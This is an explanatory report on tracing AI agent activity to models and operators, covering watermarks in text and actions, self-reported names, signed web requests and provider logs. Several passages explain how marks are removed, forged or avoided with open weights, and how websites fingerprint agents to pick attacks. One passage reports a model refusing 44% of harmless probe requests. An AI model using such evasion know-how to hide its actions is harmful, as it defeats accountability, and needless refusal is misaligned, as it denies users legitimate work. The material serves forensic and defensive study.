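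The advantage over guessing is smaller in practice, because nearly all the prominent agent products listed at the end of 2025 relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so an attacker could prepare for those three families and try each in turn. Keeping the research secret wouldn't offer much protection. Lugoloobi and colleagues collected all their traces in about three days, spent $2,890 on outside model services and could train the classifier in about three seconds.

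A website has to identify an agent during its visit to exploit it, but defenders can study a stored log after the agent has left. Analysing the hospital's log wouldn't give an attacker any new way to target a visiting agent, and it might lead investigators to a provider whose records could settle the question.

Sharing trained classifiers and labelled traces carries more risk, because attackers can use the same files as investigators. Investigators could reasonably share them with one another without publishing every update. Developers should assume that hostile websites can recognise their models, and fix known weaknesses instead of relying on the models to remain anonymous.

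## Watermarks in text and in actions

The classifiers in the browsing and programming experiments needed labelled samples of every candidate model in every harness, whereas detecting a watermark requires only the key. If the hospital's intruder had used a watermarked model and left a page of text behind, the key holder might have recognised the watermark within minutes. But the hospital has mostly short commands to examine, which are the hardest kind of output to watermark.

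### Counting favoured tokens

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to leave a pattern in these picks:

1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding tokens to start a random number generator.
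2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a favoured list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a second list with the rest.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every favoured token, and the model then picks as usual.

The lists change from step to step, so the text doesn't keep returning to the same words. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count how many tokens in a passage were favoured. In unmarked text the share should be close to γ, as *BiMark* (2025) explains, because each token's place on the list is effectively random. The detector measures the surplus:

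> z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens and G is the number of favoured ones. The numerator is how far G exceeds the count expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and 70% of the tokens are favoured. A 200-token passage has 140 favoured tokens where chance would give 100, so z is 40 ÷ √50, or about 5.7. About one unmarked passage in 130 million would score that high. A 20-token command with the same share has 14 favoured tokens where chance would give 10, so z is 4 ÷ √5, or about 1.8. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a threshold of 4, which about three unmarked passages in 100,000 would exceed. With 70% of its tokens favoured, a text needs 100 tokens to reach a z of 4.

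The formula also slightly overstates the evidence that the command is watermarked. It uses an approximation that works poorly for short texts, and gives an unmarked command a 3.7% chance of having 14 or more favoured tokens, when the exact figure is 5.8%. In a log of 1,000 unmarked commands of this length, about 58 would have that many. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports the same general problem, with z-scores producing more false alarms than expected.

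### Why commands and code carry less

A 70% share assumes that the model could choose between tokens. File names and command options have to be exact, so the bonus often can't change which token the model picks. If the model has a free choice at only one token in four, and picks favoured tokens 70% of the time there and 50% elsewhere, the overall share drops to 55%. The z-score for 200 tokens then falls from 5.7 to 1.4, and reaching a z-score of 4 takes 1,600 tokens.

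Investigators could pool the commands from a whole session. A hundred different commands of 20 tokens each would give a z-score of about 4.5 if one marked model wrote them all. Repeated commands wouldn't help, because they contain the same favoured tokens. The server log omits whatever the model wrote just before each command. If the lists of favoured tokens depend on the four preceding tokens, the detector can't rebuild them for the first four tokens of each command, and the pooled score falls to 4.

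*Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) proposes SWEET, which marks and counts only the tokens where the model had a real choice. In the 200-token example, that leaves 50 tokens, 35 of them favoured, and doubles the z-score to 2.8. That score is still too weak, and the detector has to work out which tokens to count.

Prose is more promising for watermarking. A watermark's signal could build up in the change records that Pasquini and colleagues' decoy services collect, or in the fake billing chatbot's messages to patients.

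### SynthID-Text

The bonus makes a model choose some words more often than it otherwise would. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, instead alters the random pick. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes the procedure as a tournament. With m secret keys, the software draws 2<sup>m</sup> candidate tokens according to the model's own probabilities. Each key, combined with the preceding tokens, assigns every candidate a 0 or a 1. The software then compares the candidates in pairs, with one round per key. A 1 beats a 0, and ties are broken at random.

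Suppose there are two keys and the model is completing "I moved the old records to a new". The software draws four candidates: "folder", "directory", "folder" and "archive". The first key gives "folder" a 0 and the other two words a 1, so "directory" and "archive" win their pairs. The second key gives "directory" a 1 and "archive" a 0, so the model writes "directory". A detector with the keys finds two 1s for that word. Over a whole text, the values average one half unless the text is watermarked, in which case the average is higher. If all four draws had been "folder", the tournament would not have affected the choice of word.

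SynthID-Text also does not watermark a token when the same few preceding tokens have already occurred in the answer. As a result, each possible answer is as likely with the watermark as without it, averaged over all possible keys.

Google tested whether watermarking affects quality by giving some Gemini users watermarked answers and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of other users. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and people who compared answers side by side in a separate study saw no difference either. Neither comparison measured how often a detector would make a mistake.

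### Which companies mark text, and who can check it

Google made its text watermark generally available in October 2024, KEYT reports, while OpenAI held back a tool it had reportedly developed earlier. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now all mark some text.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text on Claude models launched since 2 August 2026, beginning with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark applies worldwide, including in Claude Code, in the API (through which other software calls the model) and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Desyatirikov found that by 8 November Anthropic's list of marked models also included the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5. Code carries less of the mark than prose, and Anthropic expects it mainly in places such as comments. Its explanations from August and September don't mention tool calls,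 the structured requests through which an agent acts. Tool calls may carry the mark too, since the model also writes them token by token, but short, rigid requests would leave little room for it.

OpenAI announced its own system, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, it covers ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, but only in the EU. In the API it is off by default, but customers anywhere can turn it on for some models. A custom harness like the one in the hospital example normally uses the API, so its output would carry OpenAI's watermark only if the deployer had turned it on.

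Google runs SynthID in Gemini's production systems and has released the text version as open-source software, according to InfoQ (2026).

The hospital couldn't check its evidence on a public website. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to eligible organisations such as regulators, law enforcement and independent researchers, so the police might be able to run a check that the hospital can't. OpenAI admits approved researchers and expert organisations case by case.

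A positive result would point to a developer. The marks contain no information about the customer, so they can't identify the deployer. They don't identify the provider either, because Claude text carries the same kind of mark whether Anthropic or a cloud partner serves it.

Investigators who have no suspect must also try each company's detector. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that the EU's code on marking requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Until then, trying many detectors adds to the risk of a false match. If ten companies each had a detector with a 1% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one would flag a note written by a person would be almost 10%.

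### What editing does to the evidence

OpenAI tested textGrain on English answers to everyday questions, with the detector set to flag 1% of passages without a watermark. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the detection rates reported by Search Engine Journal. In each ratio, the alternative hypothesis is that the text has no OpenAI watermark.

| Passage | Mark detected | Likelihood ratio if the detector finds a mark | Likelihood ratio if it finds none |
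|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 80% | 80 | 0.20 |
| 400 tokens, unedited | 92–95% | 92–95 | 0.05–0.08 |
| 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced | 66% | 66 | 0.34 |
| 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced | 17% | 17 | 0.84 |

A detected watermark remains fairly good evidence that a model wrote a text even after heavy editing, but a missing one quickly becomes weaker evidence against the model as editing increases. After heavy editing, its absence hardly changes the odds. Investigators often won't know how heavily a text was edited, so they should be cautious about ruling out a model because its watermark is missing.

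Changing words weakens the signal faster than the share of changed words might suggest. Xiang Li, who co-wrote the textGrain technical report, told Desmarais for *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules* that the mark depends on preceding tokens, so changing one word can disturb several positions. OpenAI also found much lower detection rates for mathematics, where there are fewer ways to word an answer. This suggests that detection may also be poor for commands, although these tests didn't measure them.

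### Testing for a watermark without the key

In September 2026, Desyatirikov tested from the outside whether Claude's output is watermarked. The probe asks the model to complete a sentence with a random choice from four words, such as names of fruit. The unfinished sentence has one of ten openings and ends in one of nine numbers. A watermark that depends on the preceding tokens should bias the choice in the same way after a given number, whatever the opening.

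A published version of the test found no watermark in any of ten setups on Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. Experiments on a small Qwen model revealed one possible reason. If the watermarking software counts words copied from the prompt as already seen, it leaves the next pick unmarked. The test measures only that pick, so it can miss a watermark that is working everywhere else.

A redesigned probe gave a clearer result. Fable's preference for its most frequent word varied by 57 percentage points from one number to another, compared with 7 for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, neither of which was watermarked at the time. When Desyatirikov repeated the test in November, after Anthropic had listed both models as watermarked, Sonnet 5's figure had risen to 47 points, but Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear shift.

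The change in Sonnet 5 is the best evidence because the model name and the questions stayed the same. The Fable result is weaker because Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than for others, which violated a condition of the planned test. An unmarked Qwen model also produced a variation of 59 points. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable but reports the formal result as inconclusive, and only Anthropic's detector could settle the question.

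The November tests also suggest that a mark may not identify the version of Claude. The shifts in Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 correlated closely with Fable's (0.78 to 0.89), as one would expect if Anthropic used the same keys for all four. Investigators who found such a mark could name Claude but would need other evidence to tell Fable from Sonnet.

### Marks in an agent's choices

Wang and colleagues point out that text watermarks can disappear when a model's reply becomes an action, since a click contains no words. Several research groups have therefore put the watermark into the choice of action.

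*Agent Guide* (2025) was an early attempt to watermark actions. At each step the model gives probabilities for a list of high-level behaviours, and the software raises the probabilities of a subset chosen with a key. A marked agent then picks those behaviours more often than chance would explain. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the effect of these changes can accumulate over a long task. If the bias caused one task-ruining choice in every 500 steps, it would spoil about 2% of ten-step tasks but 18% of 100-step tasks.

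*AgentMark* (2026) leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and uses the key only to make the random draw. Suppose an agent is tidying a shared folder, and the model puts a 50% probability on looking for duplicates, 30% on listing the folder and 20% on rereading its instructions. In a simplified version of the method, the key produces a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 selects the first option, one from 0.5 to 0.8 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third. If the number is 0.62, the agent lists the folder. A separate step then turns that decision into a command.

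Later, a verifier with the key and the recorded probabilities can recompute the number and check that it leads to the same choice. An unmarked agent with these probabilities would agree with the key by luck 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If the verifier looks at 20 such steps and requires 15 matches, the results are as follows:

- **False positives:** about 0.09% of unmarked agents would pass.
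- **Detection:** a marked agent with a complete and accurate record would always pass. If three in ten recorded steps were wrong and matched only by luck, it would pass 85% of the time.
- **Cost to task success:** the draw itself would have no effect on average, because the agent takes each option as often as it would have without a key.

These rates follow from the invented probabilities, and the rates for real agents may be worse. An agent that gives one action a 95% probability at every step would match the key by chance at least 90% of the time, so 20 matches would prove little. AgentMark preserves the probabilities that the model lists when prompted, but an ordinary agent makes no such list, and asking for one could change its behavior even before an action is drawn. A fair test would compare the marked agent with one that acts without listing probabilities.

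Other methods are designed to handle imitation or incomplete records. Wang and colleagues describe AGENTWM as placing the mark in the choice between equivalent sequences of tool calls, so that it can carry over to an agent trained to imitate the original. SeqWM, the method in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, uses patterns across several steps, and TRACE combines different signals from the same trace. Both are designed to work even when actions are missing, shifted or rewritten. According to *Is This Your Agent?* (2026), it is still an open question whether a verifier can reliably recover a mark as an agent's circumstances change.

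The hospital could not use most of these methods even if the intruder's agent had a mark. In *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), the agent's owner records the probabilities at every step so that a verifier can check the actions without access to the model. A victim sees the commands but has no such record. The method also can't mark free text such as a search query, because the model writes only one query, without the key, and the agent has no others to choose from. An agent that types its own commands would therefore have few actions that could carry a mark.

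The mark in that method encodes a number for a registered owner, so it identifies the deployer, not the model. It would suit a company that wants to prove which sessions were its own, but someone planning a break-in has no reason to register.

### Forged and misleading marks

If a detector uses the same secret key as the marking software, anyone who holds the key to check for the mark can also forge it. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* acknowledges that a key holder could generate evidence against any registered owner, and assumes that key holders are honest. A company can reduce the risk by running the detector itself and returning only the result, for example through a detection API.

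Attackers may also learn enough about a mark from a model's outputs to imitate it without the key. Researchers call this watermark stealing. Desyatirikov warns that tests for whether a mark is present could help someone prepare such an attack. The audit of Claude didn't include forgery attempts, so it doesn't estimate how often a forged mark would pass as genuine.

Even rare forgeries would weaken a watermark as evidence. Suppose a detector finds 95% of genuine marks and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, which gives a likelihood ratio of 95. If 5% of comparable notes from other sources carried a convincing forged mark, the ratio would fall to about 16. The original ratio would then be badly wrong in the cases where somebody had tried to frame a provider.

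A genuine watermark can also mislead. People use Claude to translate and edit text from elsewhere, and Anthropic notes that a translation carries a watermark because Claude chooses every word. If another model wrote a threatening letter and Claude translated it, the translation would test positive for Claude. The test would correctly show that Claude chose the words, but it would not identify the model that composed the threat.

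### Models trained on marked text

A model can pick up a watermark from its training data. Desyatirikov cites work by Gu and colleagues (2024) in which models learned a watermark's signature through distillation. In the simple token scheme, the same preceding tokens always lead to the same favoured list, so some words follow certain phrases unusually often in marked text. A new model trained on enough of that text may learn to write the same way without having the key. Marks that depend on fewer preceding tokens should be easier to learn, because each combination turns up more often.

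Agent traces can also carry a watermark into a new model trained on them. Wang and colleagues describe ActHook, which inserts keyed actions into traces that others might use as training data. According to *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, an agent trained on these traces learns to respond to a particular trigger, and the traces' owner can test for this by comparing the agent's responses to the real trigger and a false one.

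This inheritance would help a developer find out who had trained on its model's outputs. But it can confuse an investigator, because a Qwen model trained on watermarked Claude text might test positive for Claude. Behavioural matching has the same problem with distilled models.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, according to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026).

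The details are in a voluntary code, which the Commission announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). This code is separate from the one on incident reporting, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Search Engine Journal notes that the code doesn't require watermarks in free-form text shorter than 200 tokens, which would exclude most single commands. Desmarais points out that the law also sets no clear benchmark for how reliable a watermark must be.

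Article 50 doesn't require the action watermarks described above, because clicks and scrolls are not among the kinds of content it lists. Its purpose is to let people detect that content is artificial, and a mark could do that without identifying a particular model. The law helps investigators mainly because companies have chosen to comply with marks that only their own keys can detect.

California's transparency rules took effect in the same week of August, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The state's AI Transparency Act, as enacted in 2024, requires marks in images, video and audio but not in text, so it would not have required a mark in the intruder's commands or the chatbot's messages.

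### Why open-weight models escape

SynthID-Text and similar watermarks come from the software that picks each token, not from the model's parameters. When a developer publishes the parameters, anyone can run them with ordinary software that has no watermarking key. A hosting company could add Google's open-source version of SynthID-Text, and in the EU a company that offers a text-generating system is itself required to mark the output. But someone running the model privately for a break-in can leave the watermark out.

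Models can learn a watermark, so a developer could instead train one into the parameters before releasing them. Downloaded copies would then carry it without any special software. But users can train their copies further, which may weaken the watermark, and the copies already in circulation have none. If the hospital's intruder ran one of these existing copies of Kimi K2.5 on a rented machine, there would be no watermark to detect.

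## Names, signatures and addresses that agents carry

Someone who runs a private copy of Kimi K2.5 can leave out the watermark, but the agent may still carry ordinary labels, such as a name the model gives when asked or one the harness attaches to every web request. Investigators can read these labels without a classifier or a secret key. Most of them are text that somebody chose to send, so their value depends on who wrote them and whether anyone else can check them.

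| Identifier | What it names | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| A model's answer about itself | A model, family or developer | The model's training and instructions |
| User-agent string in a web request | Usually a browser, sometimes an agent product | The sender's word |
| Co-author line in a code commit | A coding product or a model | The word of whoever saved the code |
| Model name in an API response | A model, sometimes an exact version | The word of the provider or reseller |
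| Published address range | The operator of the agent | Control of the addresses |
| Signed web request | The holder of a signing key, usually the operator | Cryptography |

The operator here is whoever runs the harness and sends its requests. For example, OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT Agent, and a deployer who installs an open-source harness is the operator of that harness.

### Asking a model what it is

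In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each. Only 8% of the 250 answers gave the exact model, and all of those came from Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax-M3. Another 56% were correct but incomplete, and most of these gave only the developer or model family. About 10% named the wrong model from the right developer, and 25% named another developer.

Repeating the question doesn't expose the errors, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In ten attempts each, DeepSeek-V4-Flash always called itself "gpt-4o-mini" and Claude Sonnet 5 always called itself GPT-5. The three real OpenAI models in the test could have made at most 30 true claims, against these 20 false ones, so an answer that named an OpenAI model was correct at most 60% of the time. Yan and colleagues treated the model they requested through the API as the correct answer,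 so if a provider had secretly served a different model, a true answer would have counted as false.

An earlier paper, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), reported better results. Four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact model. Such an answer is weaker evidence, though, if other developers' models often give the same name. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer as their own. Five of them named OpenAI, the most common false answer.

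### Why models give the wrong name

A model can't look up its name in its parameters, so the developer has to include one in training or the system prompt has to state one. Otherwise, the model gives whatever answer its training makes likely. That answer may be that OpenAI made it, because the web contains many conversations in which a chatbot says so.

Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, and sent a user who asked about its API to an OpenAI page. iFlytek denied that Spark was a relabelled ChatGPT and blamed shared training data. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that seven of 27 models were confused about their identity. The models' outputs differed so much that the researchers ruled out copying and blamed hallucination. That is reasonable evidence against relabelling, but a model could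 learn a wrong name from another model's answers and still write quite differently.

A model can learn to give another model's name through distillation. If a developer trains a model on Claude's answers, and Claude gives its name in some of them, the new model may learn to do the same. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, looked for signs of this by asking 16 models indirect questions about their origins, such as how a museum label would describe their maker. The share of conversations in which a model directly made a false claim about its origins ranged from 0% to 82%, with MiniMax-M2.5 the highest. Most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

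Krishna and Jain consider distillation a possible cause but describe their evidence as correlational. Several questions invited role-play, and the AI judge that scored the answers did not consistently separate direct claims from role-play, so the exact percentages are doubtful.

Developers also seem able to train the confusion away. The rate fell from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6. A model that names itself correctly could therefore still have learned from another model's outputs.

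Hidden instructions can replace the name a model gives. Developers sometimes release a model under a codename for public testing, and *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) notes that they set it up to use only that codename. The audit instead relied on evidence such as how a service divides text into tokens, and on 23 August 2026 it linked an anonymous model called Ox Alpha to the GLM-5.3 line from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Three days later, the official announcement identified the model as GLM-5.3-Flash.

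As in LLMmap, a false name can still help identify an enrolled model, provided that few others give the same one.

### Labels in web requests, code and API responses

A browser sends a user-agent string with each request to identify its software to the website. Kang and colleagues recorded these strings for the six agent systems in their website experiment. The browser names in the strings did not identify the models behind the agents. Strings from Browser Use and the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mostly indicated headless Chrome, which runs without a visible window. Skyvern's indicated ordinary Chrome. AutoGen's mostly indicated Microsoft Edge, although another header in 93% of its requests indicated headless Chrome.

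An agent can have an honest reason to present itself as a browser. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, write that an agent built on Chromium, the software underlying Chrome, may need to identify itself as Chromium for pages to display properly. They also warn that anyone can copy another agent's user-agent string. Even a company that publishes its strings may not always use them. Staufer and colleagues note that Perplexity published strings for its crawler and its user-directed agent, but that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, reported that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers with generic labels.

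Coding agents can leave a label in a commit, a saved set of changes to a program. The version-control system Git stores a message with each commit, and agents such as Claude Code can add a "Co-authored-by" line that credits the product or model. The line is ordinary text, so a programmer can delete it or add it to handwritten code. A harness that usually runs one company's model might also write its usual label while running another company's. If the programmer signs the commit cryptographically, the signature covers the line but shows only that the key holder signed a commit containing it.

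Commit labels are more useful when nobody has a reason to hide anything. If a company finds the same security flaw in 20 places and the commits that introduced it are all labeled with the same model, the company can check that model's other contributions first.

A deployer's harness can also log the model name that API responses often include. This name is wrong if a provider or reseller has substituted another model. *Forty Questions* (2026) tested 96 API endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer models, by comparing their one-word answers with those of known models. It matched 92 to the advertised model. Of the other four, one served a substitute, one may have used a different reasoning setting, and two remained unresolved.

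Those results suggest that the name in a response is usually right, but *Real Money, Fake Models* tested unofficial resellers and found several discrepancies. Investigators should record both the name and the company that supplied it.

### Published addresses

Some operators publish lists of the network addresses their agents use, so that a website can check a visitor's address against them. An address is harder to fake than a user-agent string because the website sends the page to that address, so a visitor who gave someone else's wouldn't receive it.

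Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agent products they studied published both stable user-agent strings and address ranges. Six others used Chrome-like strings and home or local addresses, which made them look like human visitors. An agent that runs on its deployer's laptop uses the laptop's address, which won't appear on an operator's list.

Cloud computing also makes the lists harder to interpret. Meunier and Major describe how a cloud company publishes a range of addresses as its own, and an agent company that rents machines there publishes some of the same addresses in its own list. Little confirms that the agent company is the one renting the machines at those addresses. If the agent company gave up a machine and forgot to update its list, the next customer's traffic would appear to come from the agent.

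For the hospital, the likeliest result is a match with a cloud company's general list, which wouldn't identify the agent product or the model.

### How a signed web request works

A cryptographic signature lets a website check an agent's label without relying on the agent's address. RFC 9421 is the general standard for signing parts of a web request. The Web Bot Auth group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is adapting it for agents and other automated visitors. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the group adopted a draft on 1 September 2026. The draft, by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google, is still a work in progress.

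Suppose an agent visits the hospital's appointment website to book a visit for a patient:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard location on its own website.
2. The agent chooses which parts of the request to sign. They must include the hospital site's name or the full address of the page. The agent adds the time, an expiry time, a code that identifies the key, and a tag showing that this is a Web Bot Auth signature.
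3. The agent signs this information with the private key and sends the signature in the request's headers. Another header can tell the hospital where to find the public key.
4. The hospital's site obtains the public key, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed a signed part, the check fails.

A thief who copied the signature couldn't use it on another website, because it covers the hospital site's name. To limit reuse on the same site, Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and contain a random number that the agent uses only once. The site has to store the numbers it has already received, or it could still accept a copied request.

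The minimum signature is weak evidence of what the agent did. It can cover the site's name without covering the page or the action, so a dishonest person could change "view appointment" to "cancel appointment" in a stored request without invalidating the signature. Agents may sign more than the minimum, so a site that wants to use signatures in an investigation should ask them to sign the full address, the type of request and its contents.

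The draft also forbids operators from sharing a secret key with the websites their agents visit. If the hospital held the agent's key, the operator could claim that the hospital had forged the signature.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed the request. Under the draft, the key should represent a company, a role or an automated service, and operators must not tie it to a particular person. The hospital would learn which operator to contact but not which customer gave the agent its task. If someone had stolen the key, the hospital would contact the wrong party until the operator noticed and replaced the key.

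The signature usually contains nothing about the model. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 products on sale at the end of 2025, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. OpenAI runs its own models, so a signature from ChatGPT Agent would allow a reasonable guess at the model's developer but not its version. If a product lets customers choose among GPT, Claude and Gemini, such a signature wouldn't even identify the developer.

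Cloudflare checks signatures on behalf of websites through a programme called Signed agents. However, a valid signature may not show that a model was involved at all. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can send requests under an authenticated agent identity, just as a program can log in with a person's password.

Web signatures also don't cover every kind of connection. The intruder in the hospital example reached the file server with a login command, so there was no web request to carry a signature or a user-agent string.

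### Putting the model into the identifier

Some proposed identifiers describe the AI system as well as its operator. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues suggested giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information about that system. They compared this to aircraft identifiers, which can lead both to one particular Boeing 747 and to information about others of the same type. An investigator could similarly use an agent's identifier to look up one session and find others that might share a fault.

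Later proposals mostly focus on who is responsible for an agent. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) would have agents declare in each web request their identity, the user they represent and their purpose. A website could check the operator's signature against a public registry, as mail servers check that a message comes from the domain it claims. A separate token would link the agent to the user's existing account without revealing who the user is. Unlike a Web Bot Auth key, the token could help investigators trace the deployer if whoever holds the account records cooperates.

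*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards, describes an IETF proposal for credentials that name individual agents within an organisation. Each name is the organisation's domain followed by a path. An organisation could put the model's name in the path, but the credential would prove only that the organisation chose that name.

The same problem affects any identifier that the harness's operator signs. Suppose the agent on the appointment website declares "model: Claude Opus 5.5" and its operator signs the declaration. The hospital can verify that the operator made this claim, but the operator could be mistaken or lying.

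For better evidence, the provider would have to sign the model name, because it knows which model it ran. It could attach a signed receipt to each response, containing the exact model version, the time and a code computed from the response. The harness could then pass the receipt to the website. The website would also need a way to connect the receipt to the action it saw. Without one, an operator could attach a genuine Claude receipt to an action that another model had chosen. Receipts could also reveal commercial information, such as which model a product uses for which task.

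### Checking the path through a reseller

A reseller could send the request to a cheaper provider than the one the deployer chose, and it can read every prompt and response. *TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the deployer's agent check which provider the reseller reached.

The agent and the reseller set up an encrypted connection to the provider together, acting as one customer, and the agent checks the provider's identity itself. Each then holds part of the key for sending requests, so the reseller can't send a different request on its own. The agent contributes the prompt and the reseller contributes its account credentials, without either seeing the other's part. Only the agent can read the response. To settle the bill, it reports how much text the model processed and proves mathematically that the figure matches the provider's response.

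In the researchers' tests, preparing a request this way added an average of 0.19 seconds of computing time. Providers wouldn't have to change their systems, which should make adoption easier.

TrustedARI provides evidence that a response came from a particular provider and wasn't altered on the way. It doesn't prove which model ran, because its design assumes the provider is honest. If a hosting company served a smaller Qwen model under the name of a larger one, TrustedARI would correctly show that the response came from that company. Detecting the switch would require other evidence, such as behavioural tests or a signed report from the company's hardware about the weights it loaded.

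At first, only the deployer and the reseller would have the evidence, so the hospital could use it only if one of them cooperated. A deployer who planned the break-in could also choose a reseller without such a system.

### Agents with no label or a false one

The main objection to all these schemes is that an agent acting without authorisation may carry no label, or somebody else's. Meunier and Major accept this limit for signatures. If an agent doesn't want to identify itself, they write, "this is not the right choice of protocol for it."

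Defenders of labels reply that labels still help websites sort the rest of the traffic. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a possible two-tier web in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. Investigators could start with the anonymous sessions, but they shouldn't automatically clear the signed ones, because a customer can misuse a legitimate product.

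A missing signature is stronger evidence that an agent is unauthorised when more lawful agents sign. Suppose 95% of unauthorised agents are unsigned. If 90% of lawful agents are unsigned too, a missing signature is very weak evidence. If only 5% of lawful agents are unsigned, an unauthorised agent is 19 times as likely as a lawful one to lack a signature. Even then, if one agent session in 100 is unauthorised, only about 16% of unsigned sessions would be unauthorised. At the end of 2025, only one of 30 products signed, so the first case was much closer to reality.

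The objection is weaker for accidents. A deployer whose agent cancels the wrong hospital appointments had no reason to hide the agent's label beforehand, so the hospital could contact the operator at once. If labels also name the model, they could help investigators pool reports of a fault that every copy shares.

A website can check a doubtful label by testing the agent's behaviour while it is still connected. In CAPTA, Yan and colleagues replace the usual test of whether a visitor is human with multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. When they asked models to choose one African animal, GPT-5.6 Luna picked the giraffe in all 20 trials, Kimi K2.6 picked the lion in all 20, and Claude Sonnet 5 picked the elephant in 18. Answers to ten such questions identified the model from among 25 with 99% accuracy.

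The method also worked in four common harnesses without separate enrolment in each, averaging 99.7% accuracy with 30 answers and seven candidate models. The browsing classifier, by contrast, did little better than guessing after a change of harness. But an operator who recognised the questions could have the agent answer at random. The method also requires an agent that stops to answer questions, and the hospital's file server asked the intruder only for a password. Yan and colleagues present the method as a way for a hostile website to choose an attack.

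## What providers' own records can show

The company that runs an agent's model receives the agent's prompts, even if the agent hides its name from websites. If a provider served the hospital's intruder, it could find the account and the exact model version in its records of the calls, without a classifier. Whether it still has those records depends on the customer's contract, the model and the date.

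### Matching a break-in to a session

The hospital would first send the provider the times and wording of the commands, the names of the copied files and perhaps the hash of a script that the intruder left behind. (A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file changes the code.) The provider would then search the prompts, outputs and tool calls from those times.

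Unusual text narrows the search much more than the time of the activity does. Suppose 50,000 sessions were active at 03:00 and one in 500 requested a remote login, which leaves 100 candidates. A directory called "backup" might appear in ten of them, but "ward7_oncology_referrals" would probably appear in only one.

In the hospital's case, file names are more useful than the stolen password. The harness supplied the password, so the model may never have received it, but the harness returned the directory listing to the model before the next step. A hash works only if the provider can reproduce the file exactly from the model's output. The hospital should send the script itself, because the hashes won't match if the harness changed the line endings when it saved the file.

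A session can contain all the text investigators are looking for and still not be the intruder's. For example, a hospital employee might have pasted the server log into a chatbot the next morning and asked what it meant. The order of events would distinguish the two sessions, because in the intruder's session the model requested each command just before the server recorded it and received the result just afterwards.

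The hospital can also test the provider's answer by sending only half of the file names. If the provider replies with the other half, it has almost certainly found a session that read the directory. Without a test like this, the hospital would have to trust the provider's claim of a match.

### How long the evidence lasts

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs.

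Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company doesn't keep prompts and outputs by default, except for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Its help page *How long do you store my organization's data?* says it deletes prompts and outputs within 30 days. Both can be true if Anthropic deletes most text sooner, but a victim shouldn't count on text from an ordinary session being kept for a month.

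| Terms | Prompts and outputs that the provider could search |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | Generally none in the abuse logs, though some features store conversations separately |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | Generally none, unless the customer uses a feature that needs storage |
| Anthropic API, most models | None by default, or up to 30 days according to the help page |
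| Anthropic API, Covered Models such as Fable 5.2 | 30 days |
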